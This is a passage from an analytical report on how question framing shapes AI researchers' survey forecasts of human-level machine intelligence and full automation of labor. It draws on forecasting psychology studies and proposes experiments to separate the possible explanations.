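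Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, psychologists who ran a large research team in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, tested this with a real event. They randomly split forecasters into two groups and asked one how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria was to fall within three months, and the other how likely it was to fall within six months. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report the results in *Superforecasting* (2015).

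| | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Six-month answer implied by a steady hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The ordinary forecasters' two averages imply a hazard rate of 17% a month for the first three months and 0.6% a month for the next three. A regime that survives a crisis may well become safer, but a nearly thirtyfold drop would mean that its fate was going to be settled by the end of the third month. The superforecasters' rate fell from 5.4% to 3.7% a month, which is much more believable. Nobody saw both versions of the question, so the superforecasters could not have adjusted one answer to fit the other.

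The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had predicted that the length of the period would make little difference to people's forecasts, because people replace a hard question with an easier one. For example, when people are asked how likely Assad is to fall within a certain time, they weigh the arguments for and against his fall, find them roughly balanced and answer near 50%, whatever the deadline. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, described ordinary forecasters having the same trouble distinguishing six months from twelve.

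The Syrian question is an extreme case. On other questions in the same line of research, ordinary forecasters gave higher probabilities for longer periods, but the increases were too small. The comparison also provides little evidence about why superforecasters do better. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) list sensitivity to time periods among the skills behind superforecasters' success. But superforecasters were the most accurate 2% of participants each year, and the organizers then put them in teams with each other, so talent, practice and discussion could each have contributed.

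It is unclear how far the result applies to surveys of AI researchers. ESPAI shows all three dates at once, which makes it obvious that the probabilities should differ, and its 2023 medians give no sign that respondents ignored the dates. At a constant hazard rate, a 10% chance of HLMI within 10 years would become 19% within 20 years and 34% within 40. The medians for 20 and 40 years were 30% and 50%, so they rose faster than that. Respondents who expected progress to accelerate a great deal could still have adjusted too little for the later dates, but we can't tell from the medians.

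### Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

A forecaster can be coherent but badly wrong, for example by giving 0% for every date. But Tetlock argued in the same classes that coherence is necessary for accuracy. His example was someone who gives the same probability of being paralyzed in a car accident within the next week and within the next year. The political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that this person's judgments would not be ideal but "could still be pretty good". Axelrod has a point when the probabilities are small. Someone who gives a 2% chance of AGI within 10 years and the same chance within 20 may be close to the best available estimate on both.

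Evidence that people with more coherent judgments make more accurate forecasts is mixed. According to Mellers and colleagues, most earlier studies found only a weak link. Several others tested people's coherence and gave the more coherent ones extra weight when combining forecasts, which in some cases made the combined forecast more than 30% more accurate than a simple average. In Mellers and colleagues' own experiments, superforecasters did as well as or better than ordinary forecasters and students on coherence tasks. Those tasks involved updating a probability after a medical test and choosing which evidence to collect, and none asked about the same event over different periods. ESPAI's only comparable test is whether three numbers are in the right order, which is so easy that it can't identify the respondents who reason well about probability.

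## Why fixed dates might push forecasts later

AI Impacts knew of no other field in which fixed dates consistently produce later forecasts. But psychologists have spent about fifty years comparing equivalent ways of asking for probabilities, and their experiments suggest several explanations. Most of the experiments asked about distances, exchange rates or the age at which people expect to die, so each explanation has to be checked against the ESPAI answers to see whether it also applies to AI.

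The 2023 medians for HLMI allow a simple test. The fixed-probabilities group put the 10%, 50% and 90% dates at 5, 20 and 50 years. Drawing straight lines between those points gives rough probabilities for the dates the other group saw.

| Years from now | Fixed-years group | Fixed-probabilities group, read off the lines |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 23% |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | 77% |

The fixed-years group gave a lower probability at every date. The gap is in the same direction for milestones that researchers consider close, such as folding laundry, and for distant ones, such as full automation of labor (FAOL), so a good explanation has to account for both.

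Several of the explanations below predict only a flatter curve, not a later one. If a curve flattens around its midpoint, the early probabilities rise, the late ones fall and the median year stays the same. AI Impacts described one set of curves in its chart of 2016 forecasts as "a little flatter" than the other, and the medians indicate that the flatter set came from the fixed-years form. In 2023, the fixed-years group's HLMI curve reached 10% after 10 years and 50% after 40, compared with 5 and 20 years for the other group. Both dates were twice as far away, so the curve looks stretched over a longer period rather than flattened around its midpoint.

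### Anchoring on the numbers in the question

*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's answers to shift toward a number shown in or before a question. The best-known demonstration is in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). Participants watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

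Tversky and Kahneman applied the same idea to the two formats that ESPAI would later use. Someone asked for a value that the true answer is 90% likely to fall below will probably start from a best guess and not move up far enough. Someone asked how likely the true answer is to fall below a given value may start from that value, or from even odds, and so give a probability too close to 50%.

They tested this with 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group named values that it considered 10% or 90% likely to exceed the true figure. A second group saw the first group's median answers and gave the odds that each was above the true figure. Without any bias, the second group would have given odds of 9 to 1, but its median was 3 to 1 (75%). The first group's probabilities were too extreme, and the second group's were too close to 50%. Events that the first group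 considered 10% likely happened 24% of the time, while events that the second group considered 34% likely on average happened 26% of the time.

This closely resembles some of the ESPAI results. For truck drivers at 20 years, one group in 2016 gave 90% and the other 75%, exactly the same pair of figures. But a pull toward even odds should also raise probabilities below 50%, and in ESPAI the fixed-years form lowered them. The fixed-years group gave HLMI a 10% chance within ten years, while the other group's dates imply 23%. For the automation of AI researchers within 50 years, the 2016 median was 50% in the fixed-probabilities form and 10% in the fixed-years form, which is further from even odds.

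The results of the 2024 survey on subjective experience in AI are much more consistent with anchoring on 50%. Its fixed-years medians were higher in the near term and lower for 2100 than those under the other framing, and the median forecasts did not differ significantly. A pull toward 50% would produce this pattern. Anchoring may therefore flatten forecasts in both surveys, while something else makes the HLMI forecasts later.

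Some people also write 50% to mean they have no idea. *Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life* (Comerford and Robinson, 2017) describes an example from the US Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. In 2006, 23% of those who answered gave themselves exactly a 50% chance of living to 75. When the survey asked these people what they meant, only 37% considered themselves equally likely to die before 75 as after. Answers like these would flatten a curve too.

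The listed years could act as anchors. Someone who expects a milestone in 15 years might give a later forecast after reading "50 years", while someone who expects it in 90 years should give an earlier one. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is a good test because the fixed-probabilities group in 2016 put its 50% date 90 years away. That group gave FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years. The fixed-years group, which was asked about 50 years directly, gave it only a 3% chance, although anchoring should have made its forecast earlier.

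Anchoring can also distort judgments about a series of events. In an experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, most participants preferred a bet with a 50% chance of winning on one draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws, each with a 10% chance, although the second bet wins 52% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from the chance of a single draw and stay too close to it. Forecasting AGI within 20 years is similar, since AGI could arrive in any of those years. Anyone who starts from the small chance for one year and adjusts too little will give too low a probability, and the error should grow with the length of the period. The HLMI answers don't show this growth. The average hazard rate implied by the fixed-years answers is about 40% of the other group's over the first 10 years, 51% over 20 and 48% over 40.

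The fixed-probabilities form also supplies numbers, and it asks everyone when HLMI will be 90% likely, including people who doubt that it ever will be. Anyone who sees more than a 10% chance that HLMI never arrives should answer "never", but apparently only about four of 875 respondents did so in 2023. In the other form, at least 15% of respondents gave HLMI no more than a 10% chance of arriving within 40 years, and it is hard to believe that nearly everyone with such views was 90% sure it would eventually arrive. Some doubters probably named a date because the form asked for one.

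That would bring the 90% date forward. It might bring the 50% date forward too, because people see the three blanks together and may space their answers between now and the last date. It is less obvious why it would also halve the time until the 10% date. This explanation probably accounts for some of the gap at the far end of the curve, where the two forms often differ most.

### The listed dates as a hint

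People also treat the options in a question as information about what is normal. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985), in *Response Scales*, asked German adults how much television they watched each day. Some saw a list of short times, with "more than two and a half hours" as the highest option, while others saw a list of long times, with "up to two and a half hours" as the lowest. Of those who saw the short times, 16% reported watching for more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% of those who saw the long ones. Respondents apparently assumed that the middle of the scale described an average viewer and placed themselves in relation to it.

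A researcher who reads "10 years, 20 years, 50 years" might likewise conclude that the organizers consider all three reasonable dates for the milestone. For a task like folding laundry, the mention of 50 years suggests that the problem is harder than it looks. This explanation fits the 2016 answers for laundry and most of the other narrow tasks.

For remote milestones, the hint should push forecasts earlier, because a list that stops at 50 years suggests that full automation could well happen within 50 years. But the fixed-years group was more skeptical about FAOL in both 2016 and 2023. The list for HLMI stopped at 40 years because of the typo, but everyone given the fixed-years form saw that list, so there is no comparison group that saw a different one.

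A similar argument arose over LEAP in November 2025. The panel had asked members which of three scenarios, slow, moderate or rapid progress, would best match the state of AI at the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, argued that the list could pull answers toward fast progress because it had no option for stagnation. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that "best matching" also covered anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Respondents saw only one version of the list, so the results cannot show whether it skewed their answers.

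### Spreading probability over the options

In a related bias, which psychologists call *partition dependence*, people's answers vary with how many possibilities a question lists. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean toward an equal split across the events the question lists separately. They suggest that people start by giving every event the same probability and then adjust too little.

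*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of earlier work by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, gives a weather example. Asking how likely Sunday is to be hotter than every other day next week brings two possibilities to mind, so the natural starting point is 1/2. Asking how likely next week's hottest day is to be Sunday brings seven to mind, so the starting point is 1/7.

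*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models the bias as a mixture of what a person believes and an equal split. In simplified form, with *n* events and a weight *w* on the equal split:

judged probability = (1 − *w*) × believed probability + *w* × 1/*n*

Three dates divide the future into four periods, including the one after the last date. An equal split would give each period 25%, for cumulative probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. These happen to be close to the 23%, 50% and 77% implied by the fixed-probabilities answers for HLMI in 2023. If both groups held the beliefs implied by those answers, partition dependence would have left the fixed-years answers almost unchanged, but the actual medians were 10%, 30% and 50%.

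This explanation fits the FAOL answers even less well. Suppose a respondent privately gives full automation a 10% chance within 50 years, as the fixed-probabilities group did in 2016, and puts a weight of 20% on the equal split. The formula lowers the 90% chance of a later date to 77%, so the respondent would report a 23% chance within 50 years, but the actual median was 3%.

A bias toward an equal split would push forecasts for close milestones later, as observed, because it takes probability away from the first period. But the bias would have to be very strong. Lowering the 2016 laundry forecast for ten years from the fixed-probabilities group's 90% to the other group's 55% would require a weight of 54% on the equal split, so the number of blanks on the form would have influenced respondents more than their own opinion did.

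### How the question describes the event

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. They asked Stanford students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. Students who judged "natural causes" gave an average of 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. Naming the parts had brought to mind possibilities that the general phrase did not.

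In the theory, each description has a level of support, *s*, which reflects the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

P(A rather than B) = *s*(A) / [*s*(A) + *s*(B)]

Both ESPAI forms define HLMI the same way, so the theory predicts no gap from the definition itself, but the wording after it differs. "How many years until you expect" assumes HLMI will arrive and leaves only the date open. "How likely is it that HLMI exists" raises the possibility that it won't, and may lead people to think about obstacles. If someone starts with equal support for arrival and non-arrival within 20 years, say 3 units each, their answer is 50%. If the second wording brings enough obstacles to mind to raise the support for non-arrival to 7, their answer falls to 30%.

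This version fits the survey data better than anchoring or partition dependence because it predicts lower probabilities at every date, for both near and distant milestones. But much of that fit comes from an assumption chosen after the answers were known. A question that names an event could just as easily make people think of reasons it would happen, and research on lifespan suggests that it usually does.

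### The parallel with estimates of lifespan

Surveys can ask people how likely they are to be dead by a certain age or at what age they expect to die, much as ESPAI asks about HLMI in two forms. The wording of the first question affects the answers. In *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, Payne, Sagara and colleagues (2013) asked some people for the chance that they would live to various ages and others for the chance that they would die by those ages. For each person, the two chances must add up to 100%. Across three studies with 2,300 respondents, the answers implied a life expectancy 7.4 to 9.2 years longer when the question was about living.

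Payne and colleagues think that each wording brings different information to mind, so a question about living makes people think of reasons for a long life. If AI researchers reacted the same way, asking how likely HLMI is to exist would lead them to think of reasons it might arrive. Fixed-years forecasts would then be too early, which is the opposite of what the presupposition argument requires.

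Comerford and Robinson added the comparison that matters most for AGI forecasts, between giving probabilities for fixed ages and naming an age. They randomly assigned people in Britain, 417 of whom gave usable answers, to the "live to" or "die by" wording. Within each wording, some people gave probabilities for the ages of 65, 75, 85 and 95, and others named an age. Comerford and Robinson fitted a curve to the probabilities and took the age at which death became 50% likely. The table shows how far each of the four averages is above the lowest.

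| Wording | Probabilities at fixed ages | A single age |
|---|---|---|
| "Die by" | lowest average | 9 years later |
| "Live to" | 6 to 7 years later | about 6 years later |

The "die by" row is the closest match to ESPAI, because dying by an age and HLMI existing by a year both involve an event happening by a deadline. In that row, asking about fixed ages gave estimates nine years earlier than asking directly, whereas ESPAI's fixed years gave later forecasts for HLMI. With the "live to" wording, the two methods agreed to within about a year. Fixed dates therefore do not always make forecasts later, and their effect can depend on how the question describes the event.

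The parallel has limits. Comerford and Robinson asked for one age, while ESPAI asks for dates at three levels of probability. People also know that death is certain and roughly when it tends to come, but AGI has never arrived before. Comerford and Robinson say they cannot explain why the "die by" wording lowered life expectancy estimates in one method and raised them in the other. They did confirm the increase in a representative British sample, where people gave an average age of 83.5 when asked what age they would die by and 81.7 when asked what age they would live to.

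Systematic mistakes in turning a belief into a percentage may partly explain the probability answers. If someone always reports five points too much, a believed 15% chance of being alive at some age becomes 20%. The same person's 85% chance of being dead becomes 90%, which leaves only 10% for being alive. The data contain some signs of such errors. Of the 21 people under 65 who said they were certain of reaching 65, 18 had the "live to" wording. Another 28 of the 220 people who gave probabilities gave answers implying that they were more likely to be alive at an older age than at a younger one, and 24 of them had the "die by" wording.

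The error could explain the ESPAI gap only if it ran the other way and researchers reported lower probabilities than they believe. If they did, asking for the chance that HLMI does *not* exist by a given year would make their forecasts earlier.

Faro, Tetik and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Frames of Life Expectancy*, found that a period feels shorter when people read it as time left ("34 more years") than when they read it as a future age ("until the age of 84"). Both forms of the ESPAI question count in years from now, so this effect should influence both groups and is unlikely to explain the difference between their forecasts.

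### Overconfidence that depends on the format

People are usually overconfident when they produce a range themselves. Tversky and Kahneman reported that in most studies about 30% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. In *The Naïve Intuitive Statistician*, Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007) explain why people are less overconfident when they judge a range that someone else supplies. In their account, people recall a handful of similar cases and assume the rest are like them. Such a small sample gives a fair estimate of what share of cases falls inside a given range, but it rarely includes the extremes, so a range built from it is too narrow.

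If this applies to HLMI, the fixed-probabilities form should give a 10% date that is too late, a 90% date that is too early and a 50% date that is about right. The early 90% dates fit this prediction. The other results do not, because the 10% date was five years earlier than in the fixed-years form and the 50% dates differed widely between the two forms.

A variation on this idea comes closer to explaining the results. People who start from a best guess may choose the single most likely year, which comes well before the median for an event with a long tail of late dates. If we fit a log-normal curve, a common choice for skewed waiting times, to the fixed-years medians of 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40, the most likely year is only about 12 years away. Someone with those beliefs who started from the most likely year when asked for a 50% date could easily answer 20 years, as the fixed-probabilities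 group did. Both groups could then hold the same beliefs, and the fixed-probabilities answers would be the distorted ones. ESPAI does not ask for a most likely year, so its data can't confirm this.

Two experiments have compared the formats directly, with mixed results. Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, found a slight but consistent advantage for fixed values. People who judged fixed values contradicted themselves less and were more accurate, and most participants preferred that method.

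Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, found that fixed probabilities were better than fixed ranges for identifying good forecasters. They had 1,147 people use both formats to forecast quantities such as the dollar-ruble exchange rate. For fixed probabilities, people named the values they thought the quantity had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. For fixed ranges, they divided 100% among five ranges. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and in the fifth was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed ranges. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, because in simulations the scores for fixed ranges bunched together for expected outcomes. According to the preprint on the same study, errors and signs of confusion were more common with fixed probabilities.

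Neither experiment shows why one format would make an event seem further away. AGI also may never arrive, whereas an exchange rate will certainly have some value on the chosen day.

### Percentages and odds

The largest framing effect in this area involves the risk of human extinction. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the 2022 tournament, describes this effect among members of the public from a sample of 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median probability of 5% for extinction by 2100, close to the 6% given by the tournament's experts and above the 1% given by its superforecasters.

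In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities written as odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. The median answer fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

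The follow-up switched to odds and also gave examples, so the format may not explain the whole effect. Several of the examples were extremely unlikely events, and respondents could have anchored on them or taken them as a hint about the normal size of such risks. In the online discussion of the report, readers suggested repeating the test with the same examples written as percentages, or with odds and less extreme examples. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among experts, who had mostly thought about the subject before, and among superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities.

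Grace gives several reasons not to apply the result to AI researchers. Someone who believed the risk was one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, which would not easily explain a median of 5%. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and they probably did not mean a tiny risk. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI had had more opportunity to compare the risk with other rare events, but their estimates were similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who had not. Grace also knew of no other study that had found such an effect.

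These arguments are reasonable, but nobody has reported the same test on AI researchers. The result can't explain the gap in timelines, because both ESPAI forms use percentages. It matters more for the very small answers in the fixed-years form, such as the 2016 median of 0.01% for full automation within 20 years. Few people have a settled opinion on whether such a chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, so the format could strongly affect the number they write.

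### An experiment that would separate the explanations

ESPAI has always compared one fixed-years form with one fixed-probabilities form, and the two differ in several ways. A more informative survey would change one feature at a time and assign the versions at random. The simplest feature to change is the list of dates. One group could see 5, 10 and 20 years, another 10, 20 and 50, and a third 20, 50 and 100. All three groups would give a probability for 20 years, and those probabilities should match if the other dates have no influence.

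| Change to the HLMI question | Explanation it tests | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| List 5, 10 and 20 years, or 20, 50 and 100 | Listed dates as a hint, or an equal split | The first list gives a higher probability for 20 years |
| Add 12, 15 and 18 years to a list of 10, 20 and 50 | An equal split, apart from any hint | The probability for 20 years rises although the range stays the same |
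| Ask how likely it is that HLMI does not exist yet | Attention to one outcome, or errors in reporting percentages | The two wordings' average probabilities do not add up to 100% |
| Ask for the 10%, 30% and 50% dates | Pressure from the 90% blank | The 50% date moves later |
| Say "if HLMI is ever built" in one version and "HLMI may never be built" in another | Taking arrival for granted | The second version gives later dates |
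| Ask for the most likely year as well as the 50% date | Starting from the most likely year | Many people give the same year for both |

Researchers can't use the first change to tell whether respondents take the listed dates as a hint or split probability equally between the periods, because both explanations predict a higher probability for 20 years when it comes last on the list. They can use the second change to tell, because the extra dates create more periods without extending the range. They would also need to ask about one milestone that is close and one that is remote, because several explanations fit the forecasts for laundry but not those for full automation of labor (FAOL).

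Seeing how the same person answers in both formats would help, but ESPAI's design rules this out. A new study could follow Zhu and colleagues, whose participants answered two sets of questions in the first survey and the same two sets in the fifth, with the formats switched. A gap of several months would make it hard for people to remember and copy their first answers, although news about AI could change their minds in the meantime. If half of the participants switched in each direction, analysts could subtract that change.

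The main obstacle is the number of respondents. About 1,700 people answered the HLMI question in 2023. Eight versions would have about 214 respondents each, and the standard error of the difference between two groups' shares would be about five percentage points. The test would clearly detect an effect as large as the present gap, but it could miss one a fifth that size. LEAP could spread the versions over several of its monthly rounds. In the discussion of *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, the LEAP report's author said that the panel was already running framing tests and would publish more about them.

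## How the definition of the milestone and the preceding questions move the date

In 2023, switching between the two forms of the HLMI question moved the forecast by 17 years, while asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by 69 years. In all four rounds of ESPAI, the researchers who forecast full automation of labor (FAOL) gave far later dates than those who forecast HLMI. The table shows the year by which each milestone was forecast to have a 50% chance of being reached. Grace and colleagues report the figures for the first three rounds, and Portfolio reports those for the fourth.

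| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap | Wait for FAOL as a multiple of the wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap has narrowed since 2022, but only because both waits have become shorter. In proportion, it has kept growing.

The trend in opinion also depends on the milestone. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. By 2023, both had moved earlier, HLMI by 13 years and FAOL by 48. The FAOL date may have moved more because its probability curve is shallower, rather than because researchers changed their minds more about jobs than about tasks. When Adamczewski reran the original method on the 2023 data, the FAOL curve took 59 years to climb from 20% to 50%, and the HLMI curve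 took 16. At those average slopes, adding five percentage points to the probability moves the 50% year about ten years earlier for FAOL and less than three years earlier for HLMI.

The raw answers differ just as much. In the fixed-years form, the median probability of arrival within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL in 2016, a factor of a thousand. In 2023 it was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. In the fixed-probabilities form, the median time until a 50% chance of arrival was 40 years for HLMI and 90 for FAOL in 2016, and 20 and 70 years in 2023. According to Adamczewski's percentiles, someone with the median view on HLMI in 2023 would have ranked around the most optimistic 15% of the FAOL group in either form.

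### Why the dates are in the wrong order

Because jobs consist of tasks, a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers can also do every job, so HLMI should bring FAOL with it. The reverse need not hold, since some tasks belong to no job. AI Impacts pointed out that respondents in 2016 put HLMI much earlier than FAOL, although it logically has to come after. The probability of FAOL by any given year should be at least as high as the probability of HLMI, so putting HLMI even one year earlier would be inconsistent.

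AI Impacts asked different people about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), so no single respondent necessarily gave inconsistent answers. Grace and colleagues call the difference between the answers surprising and say they do not know what explains it. According to Portfolio, the reason was still unclear after the 2024 round. Adamczewski thinks HLMI and FAOL can legitimately be treated as two framings of one question, which should in principle get the same answer.

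Apart from the words "task" and "occupation", the two sets of questions differ in two main ways. Only the HLMI question assumes that science continues undisturbed, and only the FAOL question comes after questions about specific jobs.

The assumption about science is the easiest difference to test. Perhaps people who forecast FAOL were allowing for wars and other catastrophes, which the HLMI question told respondents to ignore. Suppose both groups agreed that HLMI has a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years if science continues undisturbed, and that FAOL would come with it. The overall probability of FAOL within 20 years would then be at least 30% times the chance of no disruption. Since the median for FAOL was 2%:

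chance of no disruption ≤ 2% / 30% ≈ 7%

For the missing clause to explain the gap, the typical respondent would have to think a major disruption to science within 20 years is at least 93% likely, or 99.9% likely using the 2016 medians. Yet respondents to the 2016 job questions, which also made no assumption about science, gave a 75% chance that truck driving would be automatable within 20 years and a 60% chance that retail sales would be. They can't have been expecting science to collapse, so the missing clause explains very little of the gap.

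### The questions about specific jobs

In 2016, AI Impacts attributed the gap to the job questions. These could affect forecasts because people want their answers to be consistent. For example, a researcher might put HLMI 40 years away if asked directly. In the FAOL block, the same researcher is first asked about truck drivers and says 10 years, then says 30 for surgeons and 50 for AI researchers. The researcher must then name an occupation that will be among the last to be automated. This seems to call for a later date than any so far, so the researcher writes 100 years. Any answer below 100 years for full automation would then contradict that one.

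Those numbers are the actual 2016 medians for a 50% chance. The median was 90 years for full automation of labor (FAOL) and 100 years for the last occupation, which is a small contradiction because FAOL includes that occupation.

Respondents' forecasts moved later near the end of the sequence of questions, not at every step. Retail salespeople come after surgeons in Grace and colleagues' list of the questions, but their median was only 13.5 years. AI research is a set of tasks, so machines should be able to do it no later than HLMI, but its median was 50 years, ten years later than the median for HLMI. The median for the last occupation was another 50 years later. The whole gap between HLMI and full automation had therefore appeared before respondents reached the question about full automation.

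This makes the question about the last occupation the most likely cause of the late dates, but it doesn't show that those dates are wrong. The question may push forecasts too late because people first think about something remote and then try to stay consistent with their answer. Or it may correct an oversight. "Every task" includes the hardest task, so someone who thinks only of typical tasks will answer too early. Having to name one of the last occupations may lead people to consider the hardest case. In that case, the HLMI forecasts are too early.

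The 2023 results show some evidence of such an oversight. Respondents put HLMI 24 years away but put solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away. HLMI covers every task, so it can't arrive before this one. The three-year difference could be noise, since only about 250 people forecast each task. Still, people who had tried to think of the hardest task would probably have put HLMI well after the latest of the survey's 39 tasks.

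But thinking about concrete examples does not always produce late dates, so whatever makes the forecasts late seems to be specific to jobs. The 39 tasks were concrete too, and respondents expected all but six of them to be at least 50% likely within ten years. When Grace and colleagues extrapolated from the progress that respondents reported in their own subfields, which they know in detail, the median was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 years for FAOL.

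*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the AI company Anthropic, found a similar contrast in a survey of the American public. 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the shares were 91% and just over half.

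These answers are consistent, because a machine could make a great discovery without being able to fix a boiler or calm a frightened patient. But they also fit the idea that people find it harder to imagine machines doing a job they know firsthand. This may also explain why the ESPAI respondents expected AI research, their own field, to be automated 20 years later than surgery.

ESPAI appears never to have asked about FAOL without the job questions, or about HLMI after them, so its results can't separate the effect of question order from the effect of the word "occupation". AI Impacts could separate them by asking half of the FAOL group about full automation before the job questions. If the group had 774 respondents, as in 2023, each half would have 387, and the standard error of the difference between their shares would be just under four percentage points. That is precise enough to show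 whether the job questions cause a large part of the gap.

### Physical work and adoption

In the preprint, but not in the journal version, Grace and colleagues suggest two more explanations based on their experience of testing the questions. People may think of "occupations" as including physical work and "tasks" as mostly mental. They may also take "automation" to mean that employers have replaced their workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

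If physical work were the obstacle, respondents should have named plumbers and roofers as the last workers whom machines could replace. Grace and colleagues sorted the occupations that people named in 2023 into the job families of O*NET, a database of US occupations. The most common were:

| Job family | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
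| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

Apart from healthcare and some of the arts and sports, this is mostly work that people do at a desk or in a laboratory. The list isn't conclusive, because the five families cover 312 answers from a block that 774 people received, and manual jobs could be spread over several smaller families. The dates are stronger evidence. In 2016 the median respondent put the 50% date for truck drivers and surgeons, who work with their hands, decades before the date for AI researchers. In 2023 respondents expected a robot to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, and AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal within 22. People who see manual work as easier to automate than research would not postpone full automation by 69 years because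 of manual work.

The adoption explanation is harder to rule out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review from the research organization RAND, states that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". This contradicts the question, which tells respondents to think of feasibility, not adoption, and defines full automation as the point when machines "could be built" to do any occupation. Hurried respondents could make the same mistake as the review. However, the review is imperfect evidence of how people read the phrase, because large language models did most of the drafting, while RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it.

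Anyone who accepts the review's misreading will take 2047 as the forecast for when the technology works and 2116 as the forecast for when the economy has absorbed it, and will conclude that AI researchers expect deployment to take about seven decades. ESPAI's respondents made no such forecast, but a government that believed they had might plan on having those decades to prepare.

The answers about individual jobs are some evidence against the adoption explanation. They come from the same block of questions and use the same definition of "fully automatable", yet in 2016 the median respondent expected truck driving to be fully automatable in only ten years and retail sales in less than 14. If respondents added time for companies to buy the machines and for regulators to approve them, they did not add much for these jobs. They might have added far more for the last few occupations, where customers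 could insist on a human, or the law could require one, for generations.

When considering occupations, respondents may also have failed to apply a related instruction, included in both definitions, to ignore any way in which being human is itself an advantage. This is fairly easy to do for tasks, because respondents can exclude one such as jury service. It is harder for occupations, because in many of them the advantage is part of the whole job. Some of the 88 people who named a job in management or in the arts, entertainment and sports may have been thinking that employees want a human boss or that audiences want human athletes.

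Opinion is more divided on FAOL than on HLMI, as expected if only some respondents read the FAOL question literally. Adamczewski found that the probabilities for FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 form two large clusters, one near zero and one near 100%, while the HLMI answers never split so sharply. The same clusters could also appear without any misreading, if respondents were each confident about very different dates.

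### If the two milestones really are different

The argument so far assumes that a machine capable of every task could do every job, but Grace and colleagues accept that the relationship between tasks and jobs is debatable. A respondent might think of a task as something short and self-contained, like the survey's other examples of folding laundry or writing a history essay. A machine might do each of these on request and still be unable to run a hospital department for a year, which involves deciding what needs doing and remembering what happened last month. This respondent should expect FAOL to come later than HLMI, and the gap between the two dates is not a contradiction.

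The 2023 answers about research fit this reading. Respondents expected AI to be able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper within 19 years and to prove publishable theorems within 22. Yet computing and mathematics was the most common category among the occupations they expected to be automated last, and they put full automation 93 years away. They apparently think a mathematician's job involves more than proving theorems.

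Taken literally, the HLMI definition doesn't support this distinction, because deciding what needs doing and running a department are also tasks. But people answer the question as they understand it, so they could still be making the distinction.

Answers to another ESPAI question limit how much of the gap this can explain. Respondents assumed that HLMI exists and estimated how likely it was that machines would be *vastly* better than humans at all professions (either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper) within 30 years of that point. The median answer was 50% in 2016 and 60% in both 2022 and 2023, so at least half of the respondents in the later two rounds thought this more likely than not.

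This is close to a forecast of the delay between HLMI and FAOL, and it is much shorter than 69 years. The match is inexact because a machine that was vastly cheaper but slightly worse would count here but not as FAOL. Even so, it suggests that a real difference between tasks and jobs explains at most three decades of the gap. The rest is more likely a framing effect, most plausibly from the question about the last occupation.

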